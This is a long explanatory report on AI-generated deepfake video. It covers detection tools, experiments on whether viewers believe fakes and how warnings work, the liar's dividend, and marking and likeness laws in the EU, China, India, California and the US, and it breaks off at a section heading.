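His nods, for instance, were closely linked to his hand movements. The model learned only from genuine footage and flagged ten-second clips that did not fit the pattern. It detected 94.9% of the clips from lip-sync fakes made for the test, compared with 17.4% when it used the face alone and 12.1% with gestures alone. It accepted 97.1% of genuine clips.

These figures come from only about three minutes of fakes. Boháček and Farid cut the genuine video into overlapping clips and divided them at random into training and test sets, so some test clips shared footage with the training clips, which probably made genuine clips easier to recognise. Current generators animate the whole body, and methods such as the one in *Talk Like You* copy a person's speaking habits, although Boháček and Farid expected fakes to struggle with gestures for "at least a few years".

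People also move differently in a formal speech than in a casual interview, so the model needs footage from several settings. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) says a similar kind of model needs about an hour of known footage. A mayor whose council meetings are online may have enough footage, but most residents do not.

### Searching uploads for a registered face

Platforms can avoid some of these difficulties by searching for a particular person and letting that person review the results. YouTube does this with likeness detection, which requires users to submit government identification and a short selfie video. The system turns the face into a numerical template and compares it with the faces in each new upload. YouTube says the system discards data on faces that do not match a registered person.

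Matches go into a queue, where the person can request removal. Rijo (2026, *Likeness detection*) reports that since August 2026 a person can also make a claim that blocks a video completely. The uploader can dispute it by arguing, for example, that the person consented, that the video is satire or that AI did not alter it.

YouTube opened its likeness detection tool to creators in its revenue-sharing programme in October 2025 and to a trial group of officials, candidates and journalists in March 2026. Gangwar (2026), in *YouTube’s likeness detection is coming to the mobile app*, reports that the tool became available in December to all signed-in users, even those without a channel.

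YouTube's system scans each video once, when someone uploads it, and does not search older videos. YouTube acknowledges that the system can miss altered videos and sometimes shows people genuine footage of themselves, but does not give a rate for either error on its help page. A correct match does not guarantee removal, because the company makes exceptions for parody, satire and content in the public interest.

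The help page also describes a search for faces only, with voice to follow. *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026) reported the addition of voice in September, but *Made on YouTube 2026* (Stout) said it would come later. Voice search matters for clips like the one about older vehicles, which put a cloned voice over real footage of Carney.

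YouTube has described the number of removals through its likeness detection tool as "very small", according to eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities*. This could mean that harmful fakes are rare on YouTube, that the tool misses them, or that the people shown choose to leave them up.

The search covers only YouTube, so it would not have found the advertisement that Judy Skene saw on Facebook. Priyadarshini (2026) reports in *After YouTube, TikTok is testing its own AI likeness detection tool* that TikTok was testing a similar tool in July 2026. Like Sora's identity rule, face matching misses invented spokespeople.

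## What viewers believe, and what labels change

When a fabricated clip of the mayor gets past the generator's filters, loses its identifying marks and triggers no detector, residents have to judge for themselves whether it is real. Psychologists and political scientists have tested how well people do this, how much fabricated clips sway them, and whether warnings help.

### Telling fakes from genuine clips

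*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled the results of 56 papers and found that people detected deepfakes about as well as chance. The researchers last searched for papers in October 2024, seven months before Google introduced Veo 3, so the result describes people judging older fakes.

An average detection rate close to guessing can hide large differences between clips. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, by Barari, Lucas and Munger, describes two experiments run in autumn 2020 with 5,724 Americans, using new deepfakes made with industry partners and a professional actor. In one, participants scrolled through eight news videos and tried to pick out the fakes. Only 21% recognised as fake a short clip in which Hillary Clinton makes an unremarkable point about an opponent's tax plan, according to Washington University in St.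 Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. But 89% recognised one in which Donald Trump resigns before the election.

Participants seem to have judged the story at least as much as the picture. Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025) found something similar in *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate*, a study of plausible and implausible political deepfakes. Its 601 participants doubted that the implausible ones were authentic footage. A mayor's warning about tap water is much closer in plausibility to the tax plan than to the resignation.

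People also rarely look for a fake unless something prompts them. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (2023) showed people five videos, one of them a deepfake. Without a warning, they were no more likely to notice anything odd than a control group who saw only genuine videos. When warned that at least one video was fake, 21.6% flagged only the deepfake, while nearly half flagged more than one video. The researchers reasonably concluded that most people cannot tell a deepfake from a genuine video, but people who flagged a single video picked the right one at least two times in five, compared with one in five by guessing.

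Evidence on newer talking video comes mostly from experiments on warnings, in which some participants saw a clip without one. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) asked viewers to rate whether a video was a deepfake, from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes). In April 2023, unwarned viewers gave a face-swapped clip 0.27 and a genuine recording of the same scene 0.33, so they were no more suspicious of the fake. In September 2024, the researchers used a clip that a generator had made from scratch after training on three minutes of footage of the actor. Warned and unwarned viewers combined rated this clip more likely to be fake than the genuine version. Even so, 88% of unwarned viewers believed the speaker's confession in the generated clip, compared with 83% for the genuine recording.

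Fakes are often harder to detect outside the laboratory. Clark and Lewandowsky cite earlier findings that people detect fewer fakes on a phone's small screen and when they agree with the speaker, and that they overestimate their own skill. Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025), in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, reviewed research published up to December 2023 and found mixed results for training and other aids. In Barari and colleagues' work, even the most politically knowledgeable participants, who did best, sorted only 60% of the videos correctly.

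Residents can also look for evidence outside the clip, as fact-checkers do. Checking the town's website or ringing the water company will probably help more than studying the mayor's lip movements.

### Video compared with text and sound

Fabricated video was about as convincing as fabricated audio or text in the other experiment by Barari and colleagues, which tested the common assumption that a fabricated video is more dangerous than a fabricated quotation because people believe what they see. Participants scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed of real stories about candidates for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination. Some of the feeds also contained an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, as a deepfake video, an audio clip or text. The video convinced 42% of the people who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%. The video made people dislike Warren slightly more than the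 other versions did, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. An ordinary attack advertisement lowered opinions of her about as much as the video did.

In *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) found that video has a limited advantage over text. They tested 7,609 Americans on selections from 72 existing clips, mostly political ads and popular YouTube videos about COVID-19. For each message, each participant watched the clip, read a detailed transcript or saw nothing. The researchers then asked whether the events had really happened and whether participants agreed with the message.

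Video raised belief that the events had happened by 0.26 to 0.28 standard deviations over the transcript. It raised agreement with the message by only 0.08 to 0.11. If ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of d standard deviations means that a randomly chosen viewer gives a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader with probability

P = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. For belief, P is about 58%. For agreement it is 52% to 53%, hardly better than a coin toss. The pattern was so consistent that the largest gain in agreement for any of the 72 messages was smaller than the smallest gain in belief. The real advantage may be even smaller, since a newspaper article is usually more compelling than a transcript. According to PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, an experiment with deepfakes made by an amateur likewise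 suggested that they may do no better than plain text.

Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, found a different result with 2,085 participants. Fake videos suggesting a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice substantially damaged reputations, but text-only fakes did not. The scandals that Barari and colleagues invented all concerned the same well-known politician, so their finding of no difference may not hold for other people.

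Another reason for caution is that Barari and colleagues' deepfakes date from 2020, when a forger could not yet generate a whole scene with matching speech. If visible flaws put some viewers off, the flaws would have reduced any advantage video has. Wittenberg and colleagues used real footage, so their results give a rough idea of how a flawless fake would perform. It would be noticeably more believable than text, but only slightly better at changing opinions. The 2023 and 2024 clips in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments already came close to this standard, since viewers who got no warning believed the fabricated confessions about as often as the genuine ones.

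How much that matters depends on what the forger wants. A forger who wants to change voters' minds about the minimum wage gains little from video, because voters can accept that a politician said something and still disagree. But a resident who believes the mayor called the water unsafe has little reason to doubt it, because the mayor is in a position to know. The advertisements with a fabricated Mark Carney used authority in the same way. For this kind of deception, the larger figure for belief is more relevant than the smaller one for persuasion.

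### What a warning corrects

A label on the mayor's clip is meant to tell residents that the speech never took place, but most of the evidence suggests that many who see the label still believe what the clip led them to believe.

In two of their three experiments, Clark and Lewandowsky showed Americans a one-minute video in which a fictional local official, apparently filmed secretly in a bar, admits to taking a bribe. Participants saw either a face-swapped version, the genuine performance, or, in the control group, the genuine performance with slot-machine noise covering the incriminating words. The third experiment, with British participants, used the clip generated from scratch, in which a fictional vegan influencer confesses to having eaten meat. The specific warning was that this video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video", while the general warning was only that deepfakes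 exist. The table shows how many people in the second and third experiments thought the person guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| Clip | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face-swapped bribe confession, 2023 | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Genuine bribe confession, 2023 | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Generated confession to eating meat, 2024 | 87.5% | not tested | 56.0% |
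| Genuine confession to eating meat, 2024 | 83.3% | not tested | 78.9% |

In the control group the figure was 10.4%. Each percentage is based on 34 to 60 people, so it could be off by as much as 17 points either way, but the same pattern appeared with two very different videos. Warnings reduced the effect of the fake clips, but much of it remained.

Some viewers may have distrusted the warning, so the researchers looked separately at those who accepted that the clip was fake. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who saw the specific warning accepted this, but 54% of those 52 still relied on the video to conclude that the official was guilty. The figure was 45% in the second experiment and 50% in the third.

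*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) discusses one explanation, which is that people build a mental account of an event and dislike gaps in it. If a warning removes the only known culprit without offering another, they keep using the original one.

The design of the experiments may also be part of the reason. The official and the bribe were both fictional, and Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that participants may have been unsure how to treat a fake video inside an invented story. They point out that few people watching a film would call a character innocent because the film is fiction. That comparison can also support the opposite conclusion, since participants may have answered as they would about a film and reported what happened in the story. The researchers also excluded anyone who could not remember where the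 official said the money was hidden. People who had stopped listening because of the warning were more likely to fail that check, so excluding them may have made the warning look less effective than it was.

Research on politicians suggests that the effect is not limited to fictional settings. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a 2021 experiment with more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults. Most recognized the deepfakes as fake and rated them far less believable than genuine articles, yet the politicians' reputations still fell.

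Spearing and colleagues ran much larger experiments, which tested an accusation instead of a confession. In each of two experiments, 1,250 British participants read a briefing about a fictional hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a generated podcast clip in which a woman says she recognised a local politician at the wheel. Viewers who were warned that the clip was a deepfake whose content was "likely to be false" gave lower ratings of the politician's guilt than unwarned viewers, but much higher ratings than people who had read only the briefing. Some of that remaining suspicion was reasonable, because the warning left open the possibility that the accusation was true.

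In the second experiment, a voice introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with convictions for fraud. Even together, the warning and the damaging introduction cut the clip's effect by only about half. An unplanned finding was that participants found the same woman more believable with an Indian accent than with a British one, possibly because British listeners are better at noticing faults in a synthetic voice that sounds like their own.

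Giving viewers more than a warning may help. Dan found that journalistic fact-checks reduced the damage done by fake scandal videos. A fact-check usually reports what did happen, which may give viewers information that a bare warning leaves out. If the mayor's clip carried the words "made with AI" and a link to that morning's water test, the test result would probably do more than the label to get residents drinking the water again. Neither Dan nor Spearing and colleagues compared those two messages directly.

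Real labels are also weaker than the ones in these experiments. Spearing and colleagues showed their warning on its own for at least five seconds before the video, while a label on a phone competes with everything else on the screen. Many platform labels indicate only that AI made or altered a clip, so viewers have to work out for themselves that the words are false. The same label would be just as accurate on a dubbed speech that the mayor approved.

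### Clips without a label, and labels on genuine clips

Platforms label only some AI-made clips, so viewers will often see unlabeled fakes alongside labeled ones. They may take a missing label as a sign that a clip is genuine, which researchers call the implied truth effect. Warnings could also make people doubt everything. Spearing and colleagues cite research that supports each possibility. Their own experiments could not settle which effect is stronger because participants saw only one clip. Warned participants also trusted the accompanying voice-over less.

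General warnings about deepfakes do seem to spread doubt. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, the general warning did not make viewers more likely to call the video they saw a deepfake, but it lowered their ratings of the official's guilt from 2.14 to 0.73 for the fake video and from 2.18 to 1.49 for the genuine one. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against using such warnings. The people who flagged several videos when only one was fake are further evidence for that recommendation.

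Labels and general warnings may affect belief in opposite directions. A label on some clips gives viewers something to compare unlabelled clips with, while a general warning applies to every clip equally. If that is right, a platform that labels a third of its AI-made clips risks making the other two thirds more believable, and a public campaign about deepfakes risks making people doubt genuine footage. Testing this would require showing people a feed of real and fake clips and varying the share of fakes that are labelled.

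A wrong label can also make viewers doubt a genuine recording. In the second experiment, the specific warning cut belief in the real bribe confession from 90% to 66%. In the third, belief fell only from 83% to 79%, which could easily be due to chance. So someone who forges a watermark on a real recording of the mayor, or persuades a platform to label it as AI-made, could convince some viewers that it is fake, but probably not most of them.

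### Denying a genuine recording

A politician may not need a forged label, because it is easier to claim that a real recording is a deepfake. The benefit of such a lie is called the liar's dividend. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) measured it in five experiments with 15,287 Americans.

The researchers presented participants with real but embarrassing remarks by one of four former politicians, two from each main party. Some participants then read an invented response in which the politician falsely dismissed the story as misinformation. One version stressed how hard it has become to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents. A comparison group read no response. The researchers asked all participants whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

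The politician's false denials raised support among participants who had read about the scandal as text. Denials that stressed uncertainty raised support by 0.17 standard deviations across the four experiments that tested them, and denials that blamed opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, 44% of participants who read no response opposed the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a denial. The denials even won some support from voters of the other party.

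Two of the experiments also showed the remarks on video. In February 2021, neither version of the lie helped. In November 2022, stressing uncertainty failed again, but blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. Schiff and colleagues suggest that people had become more familiar with deepfakes, since the share who had never heard of them fell from 22% to 8%. They also note that the second survey came just after an election, when party loyalties were strong. The wording also differed between formats. The politician simply denied the text story but had to allege that someone had fabricated the video, which may be harder to accept.

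Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, did find a liar's dividend for video. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring their words. Participants then read either a false claim that the video was a deepfake or an apology. Those who read the claim rated the politician's leadership about 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with about 3.0 for those who read the apology. Those who read the claim were also more likely to think someone had manipulated the video.

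The two studies' findings differ less than they seem to, because the studies used different comparison groups. People who apologise accept that the video is accurate, so part of the gap that Grohmann and colleagues measured is a penalty for confessing. Schiff and colleagues compared lying about a video with staying silent, which admits nothing. In their one experiment that included apologies, which used only text, claiming misinformation also worked better than apologising, and at least as well as a plain denial that didn't mention fake news. For written reports, much of the benefit of claiming misinformation may therefore come from denying the story at all, which politicians could do long before deepfakes existed.

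A politician can apparently gain from the lie by giving supporters a reason to stand firm, whether or not they find it convincing. In most of Schiff and colleagues' experiments, support rose without a clear fall in belief that the scandal was true, although a sharper question in the last one found a fall from 44% to about 35%. Grohmann and colleagues estimated that 0.20 points of the 1.22-point gain, or about a sixth, came from people thinking the video was fake. They measured that belief with a single question, which may have missed some of it.

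Some viewers doubt genuine footage even when no politician has called it fake. In the second experiment by Barari and colleagues, half of Republicans but only 20% of Democrats accepted that a real recording of Barack Obama hinting at a post-election deal with Russia's president was authentic. For a real clip of Trump urging precautions against COVID-19, the figures were 81% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats. Party loyalty affected how people judged genuine videos more than how they judged fakes. A mayor who claims that a real recorded admission about the water is fake will therefore convince their own supporters most easily.

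Video still seems to protect the public from false denials better than a written account does, because lying about a video helped the politician in only one of four tests by Schiff and colleagues. But they collected those results in 2021 and 2022, before anyone could type a paragraph and get a realistic video of someone speaking. Viewers who have seen many convincing fakes may find such denials easier to believe.

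### Repetition, private messages and fraud

Most of these experiments showed people each clip only once and asked questions within minutes. Outside the laboratory, people may hear a false claim several times and from several people. Grohmann and colleagues point to extensive evidence that repetition makes a statement seem truer. They suggest that this may explain why lies about video failed in the earlier American experiments, where half the videos were somewhat familiar to participants. Repetition would also make a fabricated clip more believable to people who keep seeing it. It could do the same for a false claim that people repeat without showing the clip, as two TikTok commentators did with the fake Carney announcement about older vehicles. Experiments that show a clip once therefore probably understate the effect of one that spreads widely. One-off surveys also cannot establish whether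 the effect of a warning fades before the effect of the accusation.

In private messages, the sender matters too. Experiment participants get the clip from a stranger running a survey, while a resident may get it from a sister who adds, "Don't give the kids tap water tonight." The resident may trust the sister more than any label, and forwarding may remove the label. Fewer strangers will see the clip and object to it than if it were posted publicly. To study this, researchers would need families or groups of friends who agree to take part, and knowing about the study would make them more watchful.

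Fraud differs from persuasion because the fraudster needs very few successes. Suppose that an advertisement reaches 100,000 people and one viewer in 10,000 sends money. That gives the fraudster ten victims. The chance that an experiment with 1,250 participants includes nobody who would respond in this way is

(1 − 1/10,000)¹²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.88

Such an experiment could correctly find that the advertisement had no effect on the average person, even if the fraud remained profitable. Participants also know that their savings are not at risk, and nobody phones them every day for months afterwards, as the callers did with Deborah Friesen. In the 2020 experiments, people aged 65 or over recognised fakes as well as younger people did, although false stories affected their feelings more. If that still holds, older victims' heavy losses may result more from their larger savings and the callers than from poorer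 judgement of video.

Interviews with victims and records from banks could fill some of these gaps, but the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says there is still limited systematic data on how common and how severe such harms are. Victims such as Friesen can describe what persuaded them, but there are no such accounts from people who saw the same advertisement and scrolled past it, and without those nobody can work out how much difference the video made.

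## Laws that require AI media to be marked

Until recently, companies and publishers mostly decided for themselves whether to mark AI media. The EU, China, India and California now require some marks. The EU's rules, in Article 50 of its AI Act, apply to any company that offers an AI system in the EU, wherever the company is based, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

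### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 puts separate duties on providers, who offer a generator under their own name, and on deployers, who use one professionally. If the mayor's press office makes a video with a commercial generator, the company behind the generator is the provider and the press office is the deployer. The law firm Stephenson Harwood points out that the duties are cumulative, so a single clip can create obligations for both.

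A provider must ensure that everything the generator produces is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The marking must be effective (people can understand the result of a check), interoperable (different companies' tools work together), robust (the mark survives editing) and reliable (errors are rare). These requirements apply only as far as is technically feasible, given cost and the state of the art. A company therefore does not break the law merely because a forger strips a mark that was as durable as current methods allow.

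The Act exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially change the material. A program that removes hiss from a recording of the mayor would probably not have to mark the result, but one that changes the mayor's words would.

The marking duty applies to providers of AI systems, such as apps and websites, but not to those who supply only the underlying model (European Commission, 2026). A forger can therefore obtain a capable model that adds no marks if its developer publishes the parameters. The Act's general exemption for free and open-source software does not extend to Article 50, so someone who builds a free video app on a downloaded model must still mark its output.

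Under the EU AI Act, deployers must disclose that AI generated or altered a deepfake, at the latest when a viewer first sees or hears it. A clip counts as a deepfake only if it would falsely appear authentic. The Act makes an exception where the law authorises the use of a deepfake to detect or investigate crime. Publishers of AI-written text on matters of public interest do not have to disclose that AI wrote it if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. Deepfakes have no equivalent exception, so a newspaper would have to label a fabricated clip of a mayor even if its editors had approved it.

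The definition of a deployer excludes people using AI for purely personal purposes. In its May 2026 draft guidelines, the Commission argued that making a deepfake publicly available is not a purely personal activity. On that reading, the exclusion would not cover an anonymous account that posts the mayor's clip on a neighbourhood page. The final guidelines, published on 20 July, largely keep the draft's approach, according to the trade association European Outdoor Group (2026). A clip sent only to a family group chat might fall outside the rule.

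The lighter rule for evidently satirical, artistic or fictional deepfakes still requires disclosure, but in a way that does not hamper people's enjoyment of the work. A television drama could put the notice in its credits, and a gallery could print it on the entrance ticket.

### August or December

Reports differ on when these duties began because the EU changed the timetable just before they were due to start. The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for all of Article 50. In June the European Parliament approved an amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *AI Act* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

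As adopted, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones only the marking duty, and only for generators already on the market.

| Duty | Start date |
|---|---|
| Mark the output of generators first offered in the EU on or after 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark the output of generators offered in the EU before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Disclose deepfakes, whichever generator made them | 2 August 2026 |

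ByteDance released Seedance 2.5 on 31 July. If the company offered it in the EU that day, it had four months to add compliant marks, while a competitor that launched on 3 August had to comply immediately.

Some of the confusion comes from official pages published before the amendment passed. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) gives 2 August as the date for every system and mentions December only as a proposal. The amendment's ban on AI systems intended to make intimate images of people without their consent also took effect on 2 December. People do not have to mark or label clips they published before 2 August.

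### Fines and supervision

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). For large companies the limit is whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. For small and mid-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower.

The Commission's AI Office supervises companies that developed both a generator and the general-purpose model it runs on. It also supervises AI systems built into the largest online platforms. National authorities oversee most other companies and most people who publish deepfakes.

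The AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that ignores its decisions. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is about €1.4 million a day. The office can also close a case by making a company's promises legally binding. It must publish its decisions, including the company's name and any fine. But the marking duty has applied to older generators only since 2 December 2026, so regulators have had almost no time to use these powers against the products most people know.

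### The Code of Practice

Article 50 does not specify which kinds of mark to use, so six independent experts drafted a voluntary code with input from more than 180 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out separate commitments for providers and deployers.

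Providers who sign must mark a video with at least an imperceptible watermark and a signed, time-stamped record stating that AI generated or altered the content. Bontcheva and colleagues require both because they think no single technique currently meets all four of the Act's requirements. Platforms often delete the record, and the watermark holds little information.

Suppose that one record in five and four watermarks in five survive a repost, and that the losses are independent. The share of clips that keep at least one mark is then:

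1 − (1 − 0.2)(1 − 0.8) = 0.84

That is only four percentage points more than the watermark alone would give. The stronger reason to include a record is that it can hold details such as the name of the tool, the time and the kind of edit, although the Code encourages these details without requiring them.

Companies may also keep fingerprints or logs of what their generators produce, which would help them recognise a clip that has lost both marks. Bontcheva and colleagues treat these as an optional supplement that is not sufficient on its own. Companies that use them must store only the output and protect users' privacy, and the Code does not commit companies to keeping prompts.

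The marks have to withstand ordinary handling, including compression, cropping, screen recording and filming a screen with a camera. Companies must also test how well the marks resist deliberate removal and copying. The Code sets no minimum recall and no maximum false positive rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies can test against their own, subject to review by regulators. This suits a field that is changing quickly, but it also lets a company choose test conditions that favour its own watermark.

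Signatories must give the public free access to a tool that detects their marks. Companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who submit very large numbers of files. Signatories must always give regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups free access, with no limit on requests. Google's public SynthID website prohibits bulk queries, so Google would need to offer these groups another way to check clips. Forensic detectors are optional because Bontcheva and colleagues did not consider them mature enough to meet the Act's standards.

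### The icon and the signatories

The Code's commitments for deployers centre on a visible label. The EU offers free icons that combine the letters "AI" with the word "generated" or "modified". In user tests in several EU countries, people noticed and understood the versions with these words better than those without them.

The icon must be visible without a click or close attention. In a video, it has to appear at the start, after any interruption and, where possible, at regular intervals. If the icon repeats, a twenty-second excerpt reposted from the middle of the video may still contain it. Deployers must normally embed the icon in the content or overlay it so that it appears to be part of the picture. An embedded icon can remain when someone copies the video to another platform, but an overlay that exists only on the original site is lost.

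By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed, according to the European Commission. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both. Signatories to the provider section include Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and the video company Synthesia. Signatories to the deployer section include Lufthansa, Getty Images and Bulgari.

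Codes of this kind have limited legal effect, and signing one does not create a presumption that the signatory complies, according to the amended Act's introductory text. The Commission still promises signatories legal certainty and less administrative work, and both it and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the Code adequate. Companies that do not sign must prove that their own measures are adequate and can expect more requests for information.

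### China, India and California

China, India and California also require machine-readable marks. Their laws differ from the EU's mainly in what they require of platforms and how they deal with attempts to remove marks.

| | Who must mark | What platforms must do | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Providers of generators, and those who publish deepfakes | Article 50 sets no duty to preserve marks, though the Code encourages it | Providers who sign the Code must not sell or promote removal tools |
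| China | Companies that offer generators, and users who post the results | Check uploads for marks and label what they find | Nobody may maliciously remove marks or supply tools for doing so |
| India | Services that let people make synthetic media | Large platforms must ask uploaders to declare it, check their answers and label it | Services must not let users remove or hide the marks |
| California | Companies whose generators have over a million monthly users | From January 2027, large platforms must not knowingly strip recognised origin data and must let users see it | Companies must withdraw a licence from a customer who disables marking |

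China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, require visible or audible labels on content that could mislead the public, as well as hidden information in the file that identifies the provider. A platform that finds this information must label the content as AI-generated. If it finds none but the uploader declares the use of AI, the platform must label the content as possibly AI-generated. If the uploader declares nothing but the platform detects other signs of AI, it must label the content as suspected to be AI-generated. These three labels give viewers a better idea of how strong the evidence is than a single icon would. They also make platforms rely on forensic detectors that still make many mistakes.

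Chinese providers may supply a copy without the visible label if a user asks. They must first explain the user's duty to label the content, and then keep a log of the request for at least six months. Someone who obtained an unlabelled clip of the mayor this way would leave a record that the EU's Code does not require.

India's amended rules for online services took effect on 20 February 2026. A service that lets people create synthetic media must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent data that includes a unique identifier. If a large platform knowingly allows unlabelled synthetic content, it risks losing its legal protection against liability for what users post. Losing that protection could cost more than a fixed fine, and the risk may encourage platforms to label too much.

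California's AI Transparency Act was due to start in January 2026, but an amendment moved the date to 2 August, the same day as Article 50. Providers must put hidden data in pictures, video and sound, offer users a visible label and supply a free detection tool. The penalty is $5,000 per violation per day, or about $1.8 million a year for one continuing violation.

From January 2027, California will also bar websites that host generators from knowingly offering ones that do not add the required hidden data. This rule addresses a weakness in the EU's approach by covering the sites where people download open-weight models. It does not affect copies that people already have, which they can still share privately.

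### Who bears the cost

The main objection to compulsory marking is that it burdens honest users, such as a press officer who has to put an icon on a legitimate announcement, while forgers can use downloaded models that leave no mark. The list of organisations that have promised to label their deepfakes is consistent with this objection. It includes the National Bank of Romania, the European Court of Auditors and seven branches of the advertising agency McCann, none of which is likely to make deceptive videos.

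Supporters can reply that providers add the machine-readable marks automatically, so a careless forger's clip will carry them too. The maker of the fake Mark Carney announcement about older vehicles, for instance, left the voice tool's name on it. But organised fraudsters can avoid the marks, as they can avoid filters inside generators, by installing another model.

The burden on honest users also depends on the type of mark. A hidden watermark places almost no burden on a press officer, but a visible icon may make residents distrust a genuine message that AI only translated. The Code's "modified" icon reduces this problem slightly, and Bontcheva and colleagues encourage publishers to explain exactly what AI changed. Providers pay for the watermark and the detector, which is harder for small companies, although they can use marking tools that others have built.

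### Origin and truth

Another objection is that a mark reveals nothing about whether a clip is true. Bontcheva and colleagues agree that a label informs people of a clip's artificial origin and is not a guide to its trustworthiness. Suppose that 3,000 of 10,000 clips on a platform are AI-made and 100 of those are deceptive. All the honest AI clips have marks, but only half of the deceptive ones do. The share of deceptive clips is then:

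Marked clips: 50 / 2,950 ≈ 1.7%

Unmarked clips: 50 / 7,050 ≈ 0.7%

On these assumptions, 1% of all clips on the platform are deceptive, and a mark barely helps a viewer pick them out. Unmarked clips are slightly less likely than average to be deceptive, but a viewer who treats them as genuine will still be fooled by half the deceptive clips.

The calculation ignores how each clip is presented, and marks are most useful on clips presented as real footage. Most marked clips would be cartoons, advertisements and jokes that nobody mistakes for recordings. If someone presents a clip as footage of the mayor at a lectern, a mark showing that it was AI-generated refutes the claim that the speech was filmed, though it does not settle whether the water is safe. A genuine clip with a false caption would have no AI mark, and Article 50 is not designed to deal with it.

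Experts also warn that technical gaps and a lack of common standards could undermine enforcement, according to Euronews' *The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes. Will it work?* (2026). The lack of standards is most serious for watermarks, because a resident who does not know which company made a clip may have to try one company's detector after another. Providers who have signed the Code have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, for example by building a shared detector or adding a public signal to each clip that identifies the right one.

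## Laws on the use of a person's face and voice

Marking laws let regulators act against companies and publishers that fail to mark or label a clip. A mayor who wants a fabricated clip removed, or damages from its maker, needs a different kind of law. Some such laws are much older than AI, and legislators in several countries are considering new ones.

### The laws that already apply

Anyone who uses a fake video to take someone's money commits fraud, whichever tool they used. Defamation law covers false statements that damage a person's reputation, such as a clip in which a teacher appears to insult a pupil. It is less suited to a fake clip of a mayor warning about tap water, because the warning does not obviously make people think worse of the mayor. In the United States, a public official suing for defamation must also prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly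 ignored the possibility, which is easy to prove against the forger but hard to prove against a neighbour who reposted the clip.

The right of publicity lets people sue when others use their identity, usually for commercial gain. In the US it exists only in state law, and the states differ most on digital replicas and on the rights of the dead, according to the encyclopedia article *No Fakes Act*. Tennessee expanded its version in 2024 to protect everyone's voice and likeness. Courts in Ontario recognise a similar claim, called appropriation of personality.

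Data protection law gives people in the UK and the EU some control over biometric data, including rights to object and to have data erased. But the law firm Macfarlanes argues in *Protect yourself at all times* that these rights offer no clear-cut way to stop someone from making or selling a digital replica.

The false advertisements featuring Mark Carney show where these laws fall short. Carney could sue the people who used his face to sell a cryptocurrency scheme, but only if he could find them. Judy Skene has a strong fraud claim against the callers who took her savings, but they have disappeared. She has no claim over the misuse of Carney's likeness, because it is not hers. In the US, a victim would also struggle to sue the platform, because Section 230 of the Communications Act generally shields online services from liability for what other people post.

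Private people may recover little if a court bases damages on the fee they could have charged for the use of their face. On that basis, a film star may recover millions and a teacher almost nothing. The teacher may suffer more harm, since a fabricated video of them insulting someone could end their career.

### Intimate images

The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 is the main US federal law on AI-made likenesses. It criminalizes knowingly publishing intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, whether the images are real or made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies.

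The Act covers intimate imagery but not invented speech, so it does not apply to a fabricated clip of a mayor speaking fully dressed at a lectern, even if the words are false. Senator Ted Cruz, the Act's sponsor, described it as the only major AI-related bill to become law in the current Congress, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

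### The digital replica right

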